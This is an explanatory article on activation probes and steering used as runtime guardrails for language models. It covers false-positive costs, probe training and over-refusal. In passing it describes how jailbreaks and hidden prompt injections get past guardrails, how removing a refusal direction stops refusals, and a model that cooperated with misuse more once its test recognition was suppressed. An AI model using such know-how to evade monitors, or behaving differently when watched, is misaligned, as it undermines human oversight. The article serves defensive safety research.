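# Activation-based runtime guardrails for language models and the cost of their false positives

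## What an activation-based guardrail does and how its errors are counted

An activation-based guardrail is a safety mechanism for a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini. It reads numbers that the model computes internally while processing a request, and a rule applied to those numbers determines whether the model answers as usual. Operators use such guardrails against a small class of dangerous requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a company's network. The guardrail also fires on some harmless requests, and the people who sent them get a refusal or a worse answer. Operators therefore need to know how much harm a guardrail prevents for each legitimate request it affects. That ratio depends very much on what is counted, and some of the measures that researchers usually publish do not directly help to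 estimate it.

### How activations arise

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the text the model first looks up a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen of them. Each layer combines a token's vector with information from the tokens before it and adds the result back:

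$$x_t^{(\ell+1)} = x_t^{(\ell)} + u_t^{(\ell)}$$

Here $x_t^{(\ell)}$ is the vector for token $t$ as it enters layer $\ell$, and $u_t^{(\ell)}$ is the update that the layer computes. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The vector for one token at one layer is an *activation*. An 80-layer model produces 40,000 activations for a 500-token answer.

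These numbers are stored in the memory of the machines that run the model, and a few lines of code can copy them without disturbing the computation. The technique is available to anyone who runs the model and has its weights, the learned numbers that define it, but not to a customer who can only use the model through a website.

The same code can also change the activations. Each layer starts from the output of the layer before, so adding a vector to the activations at layer 30 changes what every later layer computes, and so changes the text the model produces. Researchers call the added vector a steering vector. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi quotes Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, on a related experiment. When its researchers suppressed the model's internal representations associated with recognising a test, the model cooperated with misuse somewhat more often.

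### From diagnostic tool to safety monitor

Developers usually read activations with a probe, a small classifier trained on them. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, a paper on image recognition. They compared a probe to a thermometer because it measures one point in the network without affecting the network. On ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe on the raw image chose the wrong category 99% of the time, while a probe on the deepest layer they measured did so 31% of the time. The deep layers add no information about the photograph, but they represent it in a form that a very simple classifier can use. Safety monitoring relies on the same property.

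Between 2023 and 2025, researchers used probes on language models to detect deception, hazardous knowledge and misuse. The 2024 paper *Activation Monitoring* compared simple probes with strong text classifiers and reported that the probes had competitive accuracy, including at low false positive rates. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to identify conversations that could lead to significant harm.

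By early 2026, large laboratories had probes in production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed the deployment of probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced probes to flag potential misuse of Claude in real time (Fortune, 2026). According to SC Media, they monitor activations while the model generates a response. Anthropic also said that it might block traffic it believed to be malicious, and warned that this "will create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, 2026).

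### Detector, threshold, action

A probe only produces a score. To turn it into a guardrail, an operator sets a threshold and an action to take when the score exceeds it.

In the simplest design, the score for one token is $s = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is the activation. Developers fit the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ on examples of harmful and benign text, and the function $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. A request has many tokens, and probe designs differ mainly in how they combine the scores. The gate is the rule for when a score triggers an intervention. Here, the guardrail fires when the combined score exceeds the threshold $\tau$.

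The bluntest action is to refuse the request or break off the answer midway. An operator can instead fall back to a less capable model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, does this for biology. Anthropic explains that when a classifier fires, the system re-routes the request to Opus 5, which can give a malicious user less assistance. Anthropic describes the classifiers as smaller AI systems, which fits text classifiers at least as well as probes, so the example illustrates the fallback but may not involve an activation-based detector.

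Steering changes a model's activations as it writes, without switching to another model. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Anthropic's first description of Fable 5's safeguards against its use in developing rival frontier models. The description listed steering vectors among the ways to limit the model's effectiveness, and users would not have seen them operate. Two days later, Anthropic had replaced these safeguards with a fallback to an Opus model, according to the changelog of its *System Card* (2026).

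Finally, an operator can escalate, using the score to trigger a second check that takes more compute. The user notices nothing unless that check fires too. This arrangement is called a cascade. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that was tested at Anthropic on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test was a shadow deployment, in which the system scored live requests without acting on them. A probe screened all traffic and sent about 5.5% to a separate classifier, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%. For every refusal, roughly 110 exchanges went to the second check, which cleared 109 of them. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1% to compute.

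How much an error matters depends largely on what the guardrail does when it flags a conversation. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations when it was allowed to flag 1% of the others. They concluded that neither probes nor most of the language-model monitors they tried could be used alone where false positives affect users directly. They considered much higher false positive rates acceptable where a flag only triggers further analysis, and at rates of 20 to 40% their probes caught far more high-stakes conversations.

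### Two neighbouring techniques

A text classifier is a separate model that classifies the prompt, the response or both from their text. An exchange classifier is a text classifier that evaluates a response together with its prompt. These classifiers must process all the text again, and Kramár and colleagues note that this can double the cost of a service if the classifier is as capable as the model it monitors. A probe instead reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed.

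The model computes its activations from the text, so they give a probe no information that the full text lacks. A perfect classifier with the full text would therefore do at least as well as any probe. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) states this formally. Activations can offer a signal that is easier to learn from and takes less compute to use.

Safety fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that the model itself declines harmful requests. It gives the operator no separate score and no threshold to adjust, and correcting an overcautious model may take another round of training. Kramár and colleagues add monitoring because they judge that current training methods do not resist attacks well enough.

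### Right and wrong alarms

When a guardrail fires, the result is a true positive if the request was harmful and a false positive if it was benign. When it does not fire, the result is a false negative if the request was harmful and a true negative if it was benign. The false positive rate is the fraction of benign requests on which the guardrail fires, and the false negative rate is the fraction of harmful requests on which it does not. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is one minus the false negative rate.

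Both rates depend on which requests are counted. At the same threshold, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for closer study fired on 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts and 6.7% of *hard negatives*, benign requests that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how a famous data breach worked. A security researcher would therefore get nearly ten times as many false alarms as a programmer with no interest in security, and an average over all users would hide this difference.

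Neither rate reflects how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them are harmful, and its guardrail detects 90% of the harmful ones. Here is the outcome at two false positive rates.

| | Rate of 0.05% | Rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | about 500 | about 10,000 |
| Share of all requests that set off the guardrail | 0.059% | 1.01% |
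| Share of alarms that are right | 15% | 0.9% |
| False alarms per harmful request caught | 5.6 | 111 |

A guardrail that judges 99% of benign requests correctly is thus wrong in 99 of every 100 alarms. The general relation is Bayes' theorem. If $p$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false positive rate, then

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}$$

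With $p$ at one in 10,000, $F$ must fall to about 0.009%, or one benign request in 11,000, before half of the alarms are right. Better detection hardly helps, since catching every harmful request would add only ten true alarms to the 90. The figure of 100 harmful requests is an assumption for this example. If there were only ten, the stricter setting would still give about 500 false alarms but only nine true ones.

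Intrusion detection had this problem long before language model guardrails did. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered software that searches computer logs for break-ins at a site where 20 of the 1,000,000 daily log records belong to an intrusion. Even if the software detects all 20, a third of its alarms are wrong at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, and only about 2% are right at a rate of one in 1,000. Axelsson expected that the security officer on duty would soon learn to ignore all the alarms. An automatic guardrail has no officer to ignore its alarms, so it keeps refusing requests and users bear the consequences.

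### Flag rate and over-refusal

Nobody has a correct label for every request in live traffic, so an operator can directly measure only the flag rate, which is the share of all requests that the guardrail flags, rightly or wrongly. When harmful requests are rare, the flag rate is close to the false positive rate. In the example, the flag rate is 0.059% and the false positive rate is 0.05%. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report is a flag rate for the complete system, so that system wrongly refuses at most about 500 requests per million, and possibly far fewer.

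Over-refusal is the refusal of a request that should have been answered, whatever the cause. The over-refusal rate can be higher than the guardrail's false positive rate would suggest, because safety fine-tuning may make a model refuse harmless questions even without a guardrail. It can also be lower, for example when a probe in a cascade wrongly flags one request in twenty but the second check clears them all, so none are refused. When a false positive leads to a fallback or to steering, the user gets a worse answer that refusal counts don't include.

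### Why a good AUROC is not enough

Research papers on probes often lead with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, one moves the threshold from the highest score to the lowest and plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at each step. The area beneath it has a simple meaning. If $S^+$ is the score of a randomly chosen harmful request and $S^-$ that of a randomly chosen benign one,

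$$\text{AUROC} = P(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S^+ = S^-)$$

A value of 1 means that every harmful request outscores every benign one, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve.

AUROC measures ranking across all thresholds, but an operator has to run the guardrail at a single threshold, usually a very strict one. For example, a probe could score 5% of benign requests above every harmful request and the other 95% below. Its AUROC would be 0.95, yet any threshold that flags fewer than 5% of benign requests would be above every harmful request's score, so the probe would catch none of them.

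Gao found a similar result in an experiment with an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. The tools returned data containing hidden instructions from attackers, and a probe predicted whether the agent would follow them. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. Gao treats the result as thinly supported because it fell short of the minimum of 40 such cases set in advance, but two missing cases are unlikely to explain the gap between the AUROC and the detection rate.

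The threshold can also become wrong even if the probe still ranks prompts correctly. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to fire on 1% of benign prompts and then replaced the underlying model with an updated version. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of them. An update that raises every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged but pushes more benign prompts over the threshold.

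Even at a fixed threshold, a false positive rate needs a unit, such as a check or a whole task, because a guardrail may check an agent ten times during one task. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%, over ten checks and 64% over twenty. Real checks on a single task are unlikely to be independent. Gao shows that without that assumption the chance over ten checks can be anywhere from 5% to 50%, so the rate per check doesn't determine how often a false alarm interrupts someone's work.

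## Training a probe to recognise harmful requests and responses

A probe learns whatever feature separates its harmful training examples from its benign ones, and that feature may not be harmfulness. If every harmful example mentions a pathogen and no benign one does, the probe can score perfectly in training by detecting mentions of pathogens, and it will then flag benign requests from microbiologists. Each step of training, from collecting examples to choosing among finished probes, affects which benign requests the guardrail flags.

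### Collecting and labelling examples

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled short attack requests as harmful examples, and also selected hard negatives. Ordinary benign examples came from Gemini's coding and chat traffic, without personal information. Synthetic conversations added cases in which a discussion of security slowly turns into an attack, and similar cases in which it doesn't. The training set can be small. The one they list has 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary benign prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. They left out prompts of up to a million tokens because training on those cost 22 times as much, and instead tried to design the probe to handle long prompts.

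The choice of benign examples can reduce false alarms more than the choice of classifier. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied injections, the instructions that attackers hide in data for an AI agent to read. Developers usually take harmful examples from just after an agent has read an injection, and benign ones from other moments in the same attacked runs. The two groups therefore also differ in how far the conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. A classifier given only seven numbers describing position and length, without any data from inside the model, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test.

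To remove these shortcuts, Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of hard negative. A clean twin is the same moment of the same task without the injection, and a look-alike is a harmless notice formatted like an injection. The table shows how many of each the probe flagged, as medians over six open models, with the same classifier throughout.

| Added to the standard training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
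|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Both | 16% | 9% |

Each addition to the training data mainly reduced false alarms on text similar to the added examples. With all the additions, the probe caught a median 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in applications included in its training, compared with 91% for the same classifier trained without them. It still flagged 33% of harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, down from 81% without the additions. The training data had no examples of this kind.

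Writing matched pairs by hand is slow, so developers have language models write them. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), He, Sel and colleagues built pairs about chemical weapons by having a language model extract single rules from a written policy and invent expert and amateur personas. For each combination of a rule, a persona and a framing, such as an appeal to authority, they generated a harmful request and a legitimate question on a related topic. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), Ant Group's Sing Team describes similar pairs that share vocabulary but differ in intent. The team also pairs each unsafe prompt with both a harmful answer and a refusal, so that a probe can't infer the response's label from the prompt alone. A model that didn't write the examples then labels them again, and the team discards any example whose two labels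 disagree.

Labels can also come from a stronger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues replaced yes-or-no labels with the probabilities that a fine-tuned text classifier assigned, and found that both kinds of label worked about equally well. They used a quarter of their dataset because more examples did not improve the probe.

Harmful examples are sometimes scarce, particularly for behaviour that a model rarely shows. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and dishonesty on as few as one to ten positive examples. Using many negatives (1,750 in the spam task) instead of only as many as there were positives raised the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate by 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 for dishonesty, on average over the five best probes. But it lowered the spam probes' detection rate by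 about three points on text messages, which they had not seen in training. Adding positives written by a language model helped roughly as much as doubling the number of real ones, but using them to expand the set ten or twenty times made the probes worse. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes had begun to learn the style of the generated text.

### Choosing layers

Developers whose probes read a single layer usually choose one near the middle of the model. Kale and Vishwanath compared layers on a held-out fifth of their training data. Most layers scored close to perfect, so the researchers chose the one closest to the middle among those within 0.005 of the best score. Kramár and colleagues used the layer halfway through the model.

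A probe can catch more attacks if it reads more layers. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on a token's activations from all layers, joined into one long vector, $\psi_t = [x_t^{(1)}; x_t^{(2)}; \dots]$. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from jailbreak attempts, in which people try to get round a model's safeguards. With every probe's threshold set to refuse the same 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the all-layer probe, and more succeeded against probes that read fewer layers. However, reading every layer produces much more data. Kramár and colleagues could store one layer's activations on disk and reuse them for each new probe, whereas Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute all the activations during training. The SingProbe team chose three layers, one shallow, one middle and one deep.

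A developer can also choose what to read within a layer. The update $u_t^{(\ell)}$ that a layer adds to a token's vector has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token by itself. Most probes read the running total, known as the residual stream. He et al. found that the output of attention or of the MLP worked better than the residual stream in all three models they tested. They measured this with log-space AUROC, which covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives more weight to the lowest ones. On chemical weapons, MLP outputs beat the residual stream by 6.6 to 12 percentage points. On biological weapons, the best source beat it by 1.5 to 3.6 points, and that source was attention in two models and the MLP in the third. Because the best source varies, a developer has to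 test them on the task at hand.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the mean. For a prompt of $n$ tokens with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

The fault is dilution. A short harmful request inside a long document hardly moves the mean.

An exponential moving average (EMA) keeps the same weights $w$ but replaces the mean when the probe is in use:

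$$E_0 = 0, \qquad E_j = \alpha\,(w \cdot x_j) + (1-\alpha)\,E_{j-1}, \qquad f_{\text{EMA}} = \max_j E_j$$

The moving average gives older tokens less and less weight, so the length of the document no longer matters much, and taking the maximum keeps the highest value the average reaches. Anthropic researchers proposed this method in 2025 to make probes work on long prompts. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value that Kramár and colleagues used, the newest token supplies half of the average, so one high score can still set off an alarm.

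Both designs fix in advance how much each token counts. An attention probe learns it. The version that Kramár and colleagues used first passes each activation through a small MLP, giving $y_j$, and then computes

$$f_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_j e^{q_h \cdot y_j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q_h \cdot y_j}}$$

Each of the $H$ heads has a vector $q_h$ that determines how much attention a token gets and a vector $v_h$ that determines what the token counts as evidence for. The probe can update this sum with little computation as new tokens arrive by keeping running totals of the numerator and denominator.

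Dilution returns when prompts become very long, because every extra token adds to the denominator. Suppose five harmful tokens each have a weight of $e^7$, or about 1,100, and each benign token has a weight of 1. The harmful tokens then make up 85% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.6% in a prompt of 900,000. Dilution fits the results of Kramár and colleagues better than their own description of the attention probe's fault, which is that it fires too often on long prompts. When trained on short prompts, the probe flagged no long benign prompts and missed 88% of long attacks.

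Their MultiMax design removes the denominator. Each head simply takes its highest-scoring token:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

When a prompt's score is the maximum of its token scores, extra benign text can't lower it but can raise it, and a prompt of a million tokens has a million chances for a stray high score.

The design that they selected for further study, the max of rolling means attention probe, is a compromise. It takes an attention-weighted average within a window of $r$ neighbouring tokens and then the maximum over all windows. For one head,

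$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-r+1}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-r+1}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}, \qquad f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \bar v_t$$

They used ten heads and $r = 10$. The window keeps distant text from diluting the signal, and the averaging dampens single stray tokens.

For example, suppose two prompts each have 1,000 tokens, and ordinary tokens score −2. The harmful prompt contains five neighbouring tokens that score 6. The benign prompt contains one token that scores 7, perhaps the word "exploit" in a history essay. The guardrail fires when a prompt's overall score is above 0, and it weights all tokens in a window equally.

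| Way of combining | Harmful prompt | Benign prompt | Fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −1.96 | −1.99 | neither |
| Maximum | 6 | 7 | both |
| EMA, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 5.75 | 2.5 | both |
| Rolling mean of 10 tokens | 2.0 | −1.1 | the harmful prompt |

The highest-scoring window in the harmful prompt contains all five harmful tokens and five ordinary ones, so its mean is $(5 \times 6 - 5 \times 2)/10 = 2$. The highest mean in the benign prompt is $(7 - 9 \times 2)/10 = -1.1$. No threshold on the maximum could separate the two prompts, because the benign prompt has the higher maximum. The EMA would separate them with a threshold of 4, or with a longer memory. At $\alpha = 0.1$ its scores are 1.3 and −1.1, close to the rolling mean's. He and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.7 on real data and found that detection worsened with every increase.

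The rolling mean has limits too. If the five harmful tokens were more than ten tokens apart, no window would contain two of them and the highest score would be −1.2. Learned attention weights can also undo the averaging, because a stray token with a very large weight dominates its window's score much as it would dominate a maximum.

### Automated design search

Kramár and colleagues also let a program look for designs. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model rewrite a program again and again, using the best versions so far as examples. Starting from an attention probe, it generated and tested about 2,500 designs and closed about half of the gap in test error between that probe and a perfect one. Early in the run it arrived at MultiMax without having seen it, with a learned weight for each head in place of a plain sum. The final design is more elaborate:

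$$V_t = (W_p h_t) \odot \text{softplus}(W_g h_t), \qquad f = W_o\,[\max_t V_t;\; -\min_t V_t]$$

Here $h_t$ is a token's activation after an MLP, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The softplus function is always positive, so it scales each piece of evidence up or down without changing its sign. The probe takes the minimum as well as the maximum, so a strongly negative value anywhere in the prompt can also affect the result.

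Part of AlphaEvolve's apparent progress was luck, because a design's score varies with its random starting point and the search favoured designs that happened to score well. The improvement was therefore smaller on test data than during the search. The search also used some long prompts for scoring, whereas the other designs were evaluated on such prompts only in the final test. Even with this advantage, the AlphaEvolve design only tied with the rolling-means probe. When Kramár and colleagues resampled their results many times, the rolling-means probe performed better in 51% of cases.

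### Training and choosing among random seeds

Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only the probe, to reduce the binary cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

where $y$ is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a benign one, and $p$ is the probe's output. The loss is largest when the probe is confident and wrong. Kramár and colleagues processed the whole training set in each of 1,000 steps and saw little or no overfitting, in which a probe memorises its examples instead of learning a pattern.

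Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, so different seeds produce different probes. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 seeds and kept the probe with the lowest error on a separate validation set. Their error measure is a weighted average that counts false positives on ordinary traffic most heavily. On the test data, the chosen probe's error was on average 0.8 percentage points lower than the median seed's, but for half of the designs the gain was 0.3 points or less, and for one design the chosen probe was slightly worse than the median. The probe with the lowest validation error was often not the best on the test data. In one case, the chosen probe had a test error of 4.5%, while another of the 100 had 2.2%.

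The choice of design made a larger difference. With a typical seed, the linear probe with mean pooling had a test error of 6.4%, while the best designs were under 3%. Some of that gap may come from the training settings rather than the design. On 12 academic classification tasks, the same linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while ordinary logistic regression, which is also linear, reached 0.944 in earlier work. Kramár and colleagues attribute the shortfall to settings they had tuned for much larger probes. Kale and Vishwanath saw a similar effect when they replaced a common training recipe for linear probes with regularised logistic regression, which raised the median AUROC for telling attacks from their clean twins from 0.87 to 0.92 on identical data. A developer whose linear probe performs badly should therefore check the training settings before trying a more complex design.

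### Scoring a response as the model writes it

Kramár and colleagues studied only the model's input text. To stop a harmful answer midway, an operator needs a new score after every token, but labels normally cover a whole exchange and don't mark where the harm begins. Cunningham and colleagues address this in how they train the probe.

They first smooth the scores. If $z_t = W \cdot \psi_t + b$ is the raw score at token $t$, the probe uses the average of the latest $M = 16$ scores:

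$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Training averages the probe's scores over a window of 16 tokens, so one odd token has little effect and only a run of suspicious tokens produces a high score. In deployment, an exponential moving average (EMA) replaces the window because it needs only one stored number instead of the last 16 scores.

The loss then compares every smoothed score with the label of the exchange, but gives the positions different weights:

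$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{n} w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/T}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/T}}$$

The temperature $T$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate.

Training uses unequal weights because harmful conversations often begin harmlessly. Suppose two users ask the same question about fermentation, then one asks about growing a pathogen and the other about baking bread. The shared opening is labelled harmful in the first conversation and harmless in the second, so with equal weights the probe minimises its loss by giving both a 0.5 probability of harm. The baker's harmless question then gets a suspicious score.

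If a probe scores the opening at −4 and the harmful part at 4, the weighted loss gives each position in the harmful part $e^8$, or about 3,000, times the weight of a position in the opening. Calling the opening harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the loss. In the baker's exchange no position has a high score, so the opening keeps a normal share of the weight and training pushes its score down. A confident false alarm in a benign exchange takes most of the weight and adds heavily to the loss, which suits a guardrail that stops the answer the first time it fires.

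Removing either the smoothing or the weighting let more attacks succeed at the same refusal rate, and removing both was worst. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens also did worse. Cunningham and colleagues also tried training the probe with the highest score so far as its prediction, which is closer to how such a guardrail operates. Only the top-scoring position then contributes to learning, and the resulting probe was weaker.

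The weighted loss takes its weights from the probe's own scores, which are meaningless at the start of training, so an accidental high score can get a lot of weight. The SingProbe loss multiplies the exponent by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows as the predictions spread out, so that all tokens count about equally until the probe has learned to tell them apart. The *SingProbe Technical Report* compares the methods on the same model, data and probe architecture, using F1, a score that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Over eight tests of response safety, equal weights averaged 0.854, a reproduction of the Constitutional Classifiers++ loss 0.865 and the SingProbe loss 0.873. The correction for early training made no difference at picking out the harmful tokens within a response, where both weighted losses had an AUROC of 0.948, against 0.923 for equal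 weights.

*TRACE* (2026) presents a different way to learn from labels for whole responses. Its detector assigns each token a hazard $q_t$ between 0 and 1 and accumulates these into a total risk:

$$R_t = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1 - q_i)$$

This risk can never fall, so it also accumulates over a long benign answer. A hazard of 0.0001 per token adds up to a risk of 39% after 5,000 tokens. Training uses only the label of the finished response, so the risk may cross the threshold before or after the harmful content begins.

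### Requiring evidence in more than one window

Even with smoothing and weighting, a few windows full of alarming words can decide the outcome. This is a particular problem in biology and chemistry, where experts use the same terms as people who want to cause harm. He and colleagues had access to training data with many benign technical exchanges and concluded that the data alone did not cure the false positives. They changed the loss so that it uses the average of the $K$ highest window scores, with $K = 8$:

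$$z_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \text{top } K} \bar z_t$$

A harmful verdict now requires eight high-scoring windows, and a benign verdict requires the eight highest-scoring windows to have a low average score. But the windows overlap, and a single token belongs to 16 of them, so eight high-scoring windows can still come from one passage.

He and colleagues therefore add a penalty on how much the window scores vary, which discourages sharp spikes. With $p_t = \sigma(\bar z_t/2)$, so that suspicious windows count more, and $\mu$ as the mean of the scores under these weights,

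$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(z_{\text{seq}})\big) + \lambda\,(1-y)\,\frac{\sum_t p_t\,(\bar z_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}$$

The factor $1-y$ restricts the penalty to benign exchanges. Harmful exchanges can contain evidence in separate places, such as a request and a later follow-up, and applying the penalty to them tended to lower performance.

At a fixed false positive rate of 1%, He and colleagues report a detection rate 35.55% higher than that of strong streaming probes. They do not state whether this gain is relative or in percentage points. It is probably in points, because the 16.80% gain in log-space AUROC they report with it is the difference between 65.35% and 82.15%, measured on biological test sets with Llama 3.1. Averaging the top windows accounts for most of the AUROC gain, since it reached 78.83% without the penalty. The rolling-means design from Kramár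 and colleagues scored 56.50% on the same tests, although it had been among the best on cyberattack prompts.

The gains were much smaller elsewhere. In the chemical domain, the new loss added between 1.7 and 2.8 points over the Constitutional Classifiers++ loss, depending on the model. On shorter, more general high-stakes conversations, it added about one point or less, and some probes that need the complete text did slightly better.

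When a user writing a science fiction novel asked whether "Neo-Ebola" sounded too much like a real disease, the probe trained with the earlier loss flagged the question and the probe trained with the new loss did not. Most of the probes still flagged players' requests for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. He et al. also report that their probe performs worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms, so working biologists and chemists are still the users most likely to trigger its false alarms.

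## Steering a model into refusal or abstention, compared with fine-tuning

When a probe's score is high, an operator can steer the model into refusing. But the model uses the same activations for everything else it does, so a poorly chosen change can worsen answers unrelated to safety. The published evidence comes mostly from benchmarks on open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and doesn't include production traffic.

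### Computing a refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding one particular vector to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests, and that removing the same direction stopped it from refusing harmful ones. To find such a vector, researchers collect prompts that the model refuses ($D_{\text{ref}}$) and prompts that it answers ($D_{\text{comp}}$), record the activation $h$ at the last token of each prompt, and subtract one average from the other:

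$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{h \in D_{\text{ref}}} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{comp}}|}\sum_{h \in D_{\text{comp}}} h$$

During generation they add the result to the activations at one or more layers:

$$h' = h + \lambda r$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the steering strength, and the choice of prompts determines what the vector represents. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used 720 harmful prompts, sorted by whether the model refused or complied. Since both groups are harmful, much of their shared subject matter cancels out in the subtraction. Other researchers subtract the activations for answered harmless prompts from those for refused harmful ones, so their vectors also capture harmful subject matter.

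### Why steering every request fails

Sheng and colleagues applied the steering vector to every prompt. Without steering, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused about half of their harmful prompts, which came from seven jailbreak methods. With steering, it refused all of them, but it answered only 4% of the safe questions in XSTest, down from 92%. XSTest is a benchmark for over-refusal whose 250 safe prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

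On Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, the share of XSTest questions answered fell less, from 97% to 72%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, dropped from 96% to 1%. An over-refusal benchmark alone would not have shown most of that damage. Some of the apparent safety also came from broken text. In one example, the steered Llama model replied to a harmful request with encoded gibberish. The judge model could only label a reply "reject" or "jailbreak", and the vector scored 100% on that type of attack, so the judge presumably counted the gibberish as a refusal.

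How much steering reduces general ability depends on the model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) added refusal directions to fine-tuned models and tested them on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The Llama model's accuracy fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at a steering strength of 5 and to zero at 10. A similarly trained Gemma 2 9B stayed between 53% and 55% throughout.

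*RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict all this. In its tests, adding a refusal direction made three small models refuse 98% to 100% of the prompts in OR-Bench, another set of benign prompts that sound harmful, but at most 10% of harmful prompts. Adding a refusal direction shouldn't make a model more willing to answer harmful prompts. The pattern would make sense if the test code added the direction only on benign prompts and subtracted it on harmful ones, as researchers do when they study how refusal works.

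One response to over-refusal is to refine the steering vector but still apply it to every request. Surgical, for example, removes the vector's component associated with false refusals. Sheng and colleagues found that it still reduced Llama's answer rate on XSTest questions to 62%. Most later methods try to steer only some requests.

### Conditional activation steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues built a gate for this purpose in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024). Their method, CAST, needs a second vector $c$, which the developer computes from contrasting pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. While the model reads a prompt, the gate calculates the cosine similarity between an activation and $c$, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two vectors point the same way. Then

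$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \lambda r & \text{if } \cos(h, c) \text{ is on the harmful side of } \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An operator can combine several such conditions, or reverse one so that the model refuses everything except a chosen topic, without any fine-tuning.

The developer still has to choose the layer, the threshold $\theta$ and which side of it counts as harmful. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) and *PatchBench* (2026) both reimplemented CAST and picked the settings with the best F1 score on example prompts. Choosing settings by F1 doesn't cap the false-positive rate, and the score reflects only the kinds of benign prompt in the sample.

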